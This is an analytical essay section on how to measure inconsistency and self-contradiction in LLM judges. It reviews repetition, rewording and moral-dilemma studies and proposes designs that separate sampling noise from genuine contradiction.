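Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models each compare two answers on 29 tasks, 50 times per task, at temperature 1. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the majority verdict. The rate varied widely between tasks, with medians of only 4 and 6 per cent for the two models, but rates above 20 per cent on about a quarter of the tasks. One task reached 56 per cent, which was possible only because the models could also declare a tie. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so a model that favoured whichever answer came first would change its verdict when the order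 changed. The average therefore combines the effects of random sampling and position bias.

If a multiple-choice question has one correct answer and its options stay in the same order, any two different answers are incompatible. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models each question ten times and called a model consistent on a question if at least nine answers matched. On a test of general knowledge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was consistent on 79 per cent of questions at temperature 0.3, 62 per cent at 0.7 and 50 per cent at 1. Three larger models, which the study grouped as having 50 to 80 billion parameters, were consistent on 96 to 99 per cent at their best temperatures.

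At temperature 0.3, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct also varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The model was inconsistent on about a fifth of the questions, but its accuracy stayed stable because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

A model can also be consistently wrong. BioMistral-7B, a model trained on medical text, was consistent on 75 per cent of the questions in a medical examination at temperature 0.3, but only about a third of its consistent answers were correct. In a general-knowledge test, however, answers that stayed consistent at higher temperatures were more often right. For the base version of Llama-3-8B, 81 per cent of consistent answers were correct at temperature 0.3 and 94 per cent at temperature 1, though at temperature 1 it was consistent on only 11 per cent of questions. The spread of a model's answers can therefore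 indicate how likely it is to be right, as a credence should, but the medical results show that it doesn't always.

### The same judge under five measures

The figures in these studies are not on one scale. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, use two more measures. One is the share of questions on which three runs fail to agree, which they call the noise floor. The other is normalised entropy, which is 0 if every run returns the same verdict and 1 if the runs are spread evenly over all the available verdicts. With five verdicts it is

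NE = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k / ln 5

where p_k is the share of runs that return verdict k. The manager's judge uses only two verdicts, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, so its entropy on this scale is 0.38. Its expected score on each measure is as follows:

| Study | What it counts | Score of a 0.7 to 0.3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | Runs outside the majority | 30% |
| Ayyagari | Pairs of runs that disagree | 42% |
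| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Sets of three runs that are not unanimous | 63% |
| Pinhanez and colleagues | Sets of ten runs with fewer than nine matching answers | 85% |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Normalised entropy over five verdicts | 0.38 |

A newspaper could truthfully report that this judge was inconsistent 30 per cent of the time or 85 per cent of the time.

### One sample from each wording

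Many studies change the question between samples. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories (2026)* defines self-consistency as giving the same evaluation when researchers paraphrase or translate the input. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge? (2025)* compares the scores a judge gives two answers separately with the one it picks when given both, and reports widespread mismatches. Such tests aim to detect the effects of these changes, but they can easily pick up random variation instead.

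Suppose the manager words her request in two equivalent ways, and the judge returns "acceptable" with probability 0.7 under both. If she sends each wording once, the two verdicts will disagree 42 per cent of the time, even though the wording has no effect. A researcher who collected many such pairs and reported 42 per cent inconsistency under rewording would have measured only random variation in sampling.

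The remedy is to repeat each wording. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of "acceptable" under the two wordings. The chance that one sample from each will disagree is

p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

and the average chance that two samples from the same wording will disagree is

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂).

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves (p₁ − p₂)², which is zero if the wording has no effect and small if the effect is moderate. If p₁ is 0.7 and p₂ is 0.5, samples from different wordings disagree 50 per cent of the time, and samples from the same wording disagree 46 per cent of the time on average. A 20-point difference between the proportions therefore adds only 4 points to the disagreement. Comparing the two proportions directly is a better way to detect an effect of wording.

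Yagubyan ran a smaller experiment close to this design, with two prompt templates, ten questions and 20 trials of each combination. The majority verdict changed with the template in 5 of 20 cases. A judge with a steady 0.7 to 0.3 split would give opposite majorities in two such batches only about 3 per cent of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain all five changes. It could explain some of them, because an evenly split judge would give opposite majorities about a third of the time. One template also added step-by-step instructions, so the judge may have been reasoning differently, not just responding to different wording.

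### Moral verdicts on retold stories

van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged each story at temperature 0.4. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. The models judged the original story three times, and the majority of the three became the reference verdict. They then judged 11 edited versions once each.

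Some edits changed only the surface, for instance by adding an irrelevant sentence. Others added a persuasive remark, such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", and a third kind retold the story from a different point of view. The verdict changed in 7.5 per cent of cases after surface edits, 10.8 per cent after persuasive ones and 24.3 per cent after a change in point of view.

The flip rate after surface edits was 7.5 per cent and the noise floor averaged 8.3 per cent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of the edits is mostly within the noise floor, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. A rare second verdict is more likely to appear in the three runs used for the noise floor than in a single run on an edited story. When two verdicts compete, random variation alone should produce a flip rate between a third and two thirds of the noise floor, or roughly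 3 to 5.5 per cent here. The observed rate is higher, so surface edits probably do have a small effect. GPT-4.1's flip rate of 7.3 per cent exceeds even its full noise floor of 3.9 per cent. DeepSeek's flip rate of 8.2 per cent, against a noise floor of 13.4 per cent, could be entirely due to random variation.

They also ran 200 of the original dilemmas 15 times each to see whether answers that varied more across runs were more likely to flip when the dilemma was edited. To keep the two measurements separate, they calculated entropy from 14 of the runs and counted flips against the remaining one. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek in the main results, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71. The flips come from all the edits, including the persuasive ones, so the correlation is not specific to rewording.

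Sampling alone would produce a positive correlation between entropy and flip rate, even if no edit had any effect. When a model splits 0.7 to 0.3 on a story, entropy is high and a new sample will often differ from an old one. At an entropy of 0.4, the fitted flip rates were 35 to 55 per cent, and resampling the original story would give around 40. Stories with low entropy are better evidence that edits change verdicts. At an entropy of 0.05, where a model almost always gives the same verdict, resampling would produce flips about 3 per cent of the time, but the fitted rates for edited versions were 15 to 25 per cent.

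Whether those flips are contradictions depends on the edit. Two people checked 100 edited stories and judged that all kept the central conflict. So when a model blames the narrator in one version and the other party in a third-person retelling, it has given incompatible verdicts on conduct that was the same, as far as the checkers could tell. Edits that add a persuasive remark are different. For example, if the narrator admits to having reacted this way before, that is new evidence, and a careful human judge might change her verdict too.

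The models' responses to other persuasive edits are harder to excuse. In one story, a man questions his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed no one. When an edit replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. The new sentence shows his attitude but adds no information about what he did.

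Changes to the instructions had larger effects. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts on unedited stories, and moving the instructions to a separate system message changed 22.5 per cent. These figures are not comparable with the 7.5 per cent for surface edits because they come from a sample with equal numbers of each kind of blame, which contains more borderline stories than the full set. When the models received only the story, with no request for a verdict, 55 per cent of outcomes differed from the original. But 21 per cent of those free-form replies gave no verdict, so they did not contradict the original one.

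### Contradictions between translated replies

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tried to detect contradictions in whole replies. They wrote four moral scenarios and, for each scenario, three prompts in the style of each of three ethical theories: deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by their results; and virtue ethics, which considers the character of the person acting. Three small open models answered the 36 prompts. Gemini-based software and human annotators translated the replies into modal logic, a notation for what must, may or ought to be the case. For each set of three prompts, the researchers then compared the three replies in pairs.

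One study reports contradiction rates of up to 78 per cent, but that maximum is 7 of 9 pairs, from three models on one scenario under deontology. Adding up the study's tables gives 19 contradictory pairs out of 108, or about 18 per cent.

A rate of 78 per cent cannot come from opposite one-word verdicts alone. If three replies each say "acceptable" or "unacceptable", at least two must agree, so at most two of the three pairs, or 67 per cent, can disagree. On this scenario, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B had two contradictory pairs each, but Llama-3.1-8B had three. If Llama's replies did all contradict one another, they must have disagreed about more than the verdict.

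In the study's worked example, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. According to one of Llama's replies, whether this choice is right depends on motives and consequences. According to another, it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her, and on long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues translate "depends on" as "if and only if" in both replies, derive that the two conditions are equivalent, and object that they do not mean the same thing. But two statements can have different meanings and both be true, so a person could accept both replies without self-contradiction.

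The prompts also concern different acts. One describes the lie as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, and another describes telling the truth as rigid adherence to a rule. Both include the question "Is this morally correct?" A model that answered "yes" to the first and "no" to the second would be consistent, because both answers favor the lie.

The study's 108 evaluations came from 36 prompts and three models, so each model answered each prompt once. Unless the models decoded greedily, random sampling may therefore account for some of the clashes. Suppose all three models had the manager's 0.7 to 0.3 split under every prompt. For each model, two of the three pairs of answers would conflict 63 per cent of the time. This would happen for all three models together a quarter of the time, giving a rate of 67 per cent for the scenario. With 12 combinations of scenario and theory, at least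 one would almost certainly reach that rate, which would then be the highest figure reported.

The approach is still good in principle, because asking whether several statements can all be true is closer to the meaning of contradiction than comparing labels. But it needs a stricter translation and repeated samples. Without them, the 78 per cent is weak evidence that the models contradict themselves.

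### When a run settles on its answer

Counting final verdicts does not reveal when a run came to favour one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured this in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. They asked it, for instance, whether the sum of four numbers was even, and required several lines of working before the last line gave the verdict. At every token before the verdict, they calculated

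δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

where the probabilities are those the model would assign to stating each answer at that point. They counted the run as committed from the first moment when δ favoured the eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.88, and never afterwards changed sides. "Commitment" here means a stable preference between two continuations, and has nothing to do with the responsibility that a speaker takes on by asserting something.

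On average, the preference settled 17 to 31 tokens before the answer became readable. In a stricter version of the test, it still settled first, but by fewer tokens. The measure tracked the answer the model was going to give, whether or not that answer was true. In a task that compared two sums, the preference settled early on a wrong answer in eight runs.

All the main runs used greedy decoding, so the experiment does not show what happens when separate samples reach opposite verdicts. Zhang and colleagues leave that to later work and do not claim to have measured belief. Altering the model's internal activity shifted δ slightly but did not reliably change the final answer.

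The method could still distinguish two ways of producing the manager's split. If the judge answers with one word, δ is about 0.85 just before the verdict, well below the threshold of 2, so no run has settled on an answer and random sampling determines the verdict. If the judge reasons first, δ might be above 2 in seven runs and below −2 in three, which would fit Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment.

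### Repeating identical prompts

A test of any alleged contradiction should first measure how often the same prompt produces each verdict. The manager could write two equivalent requests about the customer reply and send each one 50 times, in separate conversations.

If both wordings give "acceptable" about 70 per cent of the time, the disagreement comes from random variation between samples, not from the wording. The verdicts are still incompatible, so this result does not rule out self-contradiction. But accusing the judge of contradicting itself then depends on the claim that a single speaker is responsible for separate random samples.

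Suppose instead that one wording gives "acceptable" 49 times and the other gives "unacceptable" 49 times. Random sampling cannot explain this, because the judge answers each wording consistently. The two answers conflict, much as David Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street did. If the wordings are equivalent and the runs belong to one subject, this is as good a case of self-contradiction as most human ones.

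Results in between, such as 70 per cent under one wording and 50 per cent under the other, suggest that answers vary from run to run and also depend on the wording. Fifty runs of each wording are barely enough to detect a difference of that size. Ten runs of each would be plenty to detect a difference as large as 49 in 50 versus 1 in 50.

### Asking about p and not-p separately

Let p again be the proposition that the reply states the firm's refund period correctly. The manager can ask "Is it the case that p?" and "Is it the case that not-p?" many times each, always in a new conversation. She should use plain negation rather than a pair of opposites, since "acceptable" and "unacceptable" may both be false of the same reply.

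One answer to each question tells her little. A judge that says "yes" to p with probability 0.7 and to not-p with probability 0.3 will affirm both in 21 per cent of such pairs and deny both in another 21 per cent, although its probabilities are coherent. The totals over many runs are what matter:

| "Yes" to p | "Yes" to not-p | Single pairs that affirm both | What the totals indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
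| 0.95 | 0.05 | 5% | A steady answer with occasional lapses |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 21% | Spread, with no sign of incoherence |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 42% | Spread together with incoherence |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 90% | Steady agreement with both p and not-p |

The last row would be the most damaging, because the judge would affirm two contradictory statements nearly every time. But it might only be agreeing with whatever the question suggested. The manager could check by asking whether the refund period in the reply is correct or incorrect, and swapping the order of those two words in half the runs. If the judge then settles on one answer, its two "yes" answers were weak evidence that it held both beliefs. The two answers would still conflict as assertions, if the judge can assert anything.

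### Showing the model both verdicts

In the manager's original runs, the judge could not withdraw a verdict it had given in another run. She could allow this by putting both verdicts in one conversation, attributing both to the judge, and asking which one stands. She should repeat this many times and vary which verdict comes first.

If the judge withdraws "unacceptable" almost every time, whichever order the verdicts come in, its answer is stable when it is shown the conflict, and the original "unacceptable" verdicts look like errors that it can correct. If it withdraws "unacceptable" in seven runs and "acceptable" in three, the retraction is just another sample with the same split as the original verdicts. There is some reason to expect the second result in borderline cases. van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined the written reasoning of three models and found that verdicts were less stable when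 the reasoning included visible rechecking. When models rechecked under all three forms of the instructions, their verdicts agreed across the three in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent when they rechecked under none. Harder stories probably cause both the rechecking and the instability, but the rechecking did not remove the instability.

The judge might answer that the case is borderline and that neither flat verdict was justified. That would withdraw both verdicts, and the error in the original runs would be overstatement, at least in those that returned "acceptable". The judge might also answer that the reply is acceptable in tone but not in accuracy, but a qualification added afterward would not reconcile the original verdicts if it had no basis in them or in the request.

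The judge may also retract a verdict merely out of deference to the manager. To test for this, the manager can question a verdict on a different reply, one that the judge returns in 99 out of 100 runs. If the judge retracts that verdict just as readily, the manager can learn little from its retractions about which verdicts it would stand by.

The remaining possibility is that the judge keeps both verdicts, without qualifying either, after she points out that they conflict. It would then have put both forward in one conversation, with both in its context, so separate runs could not explain the conflict.
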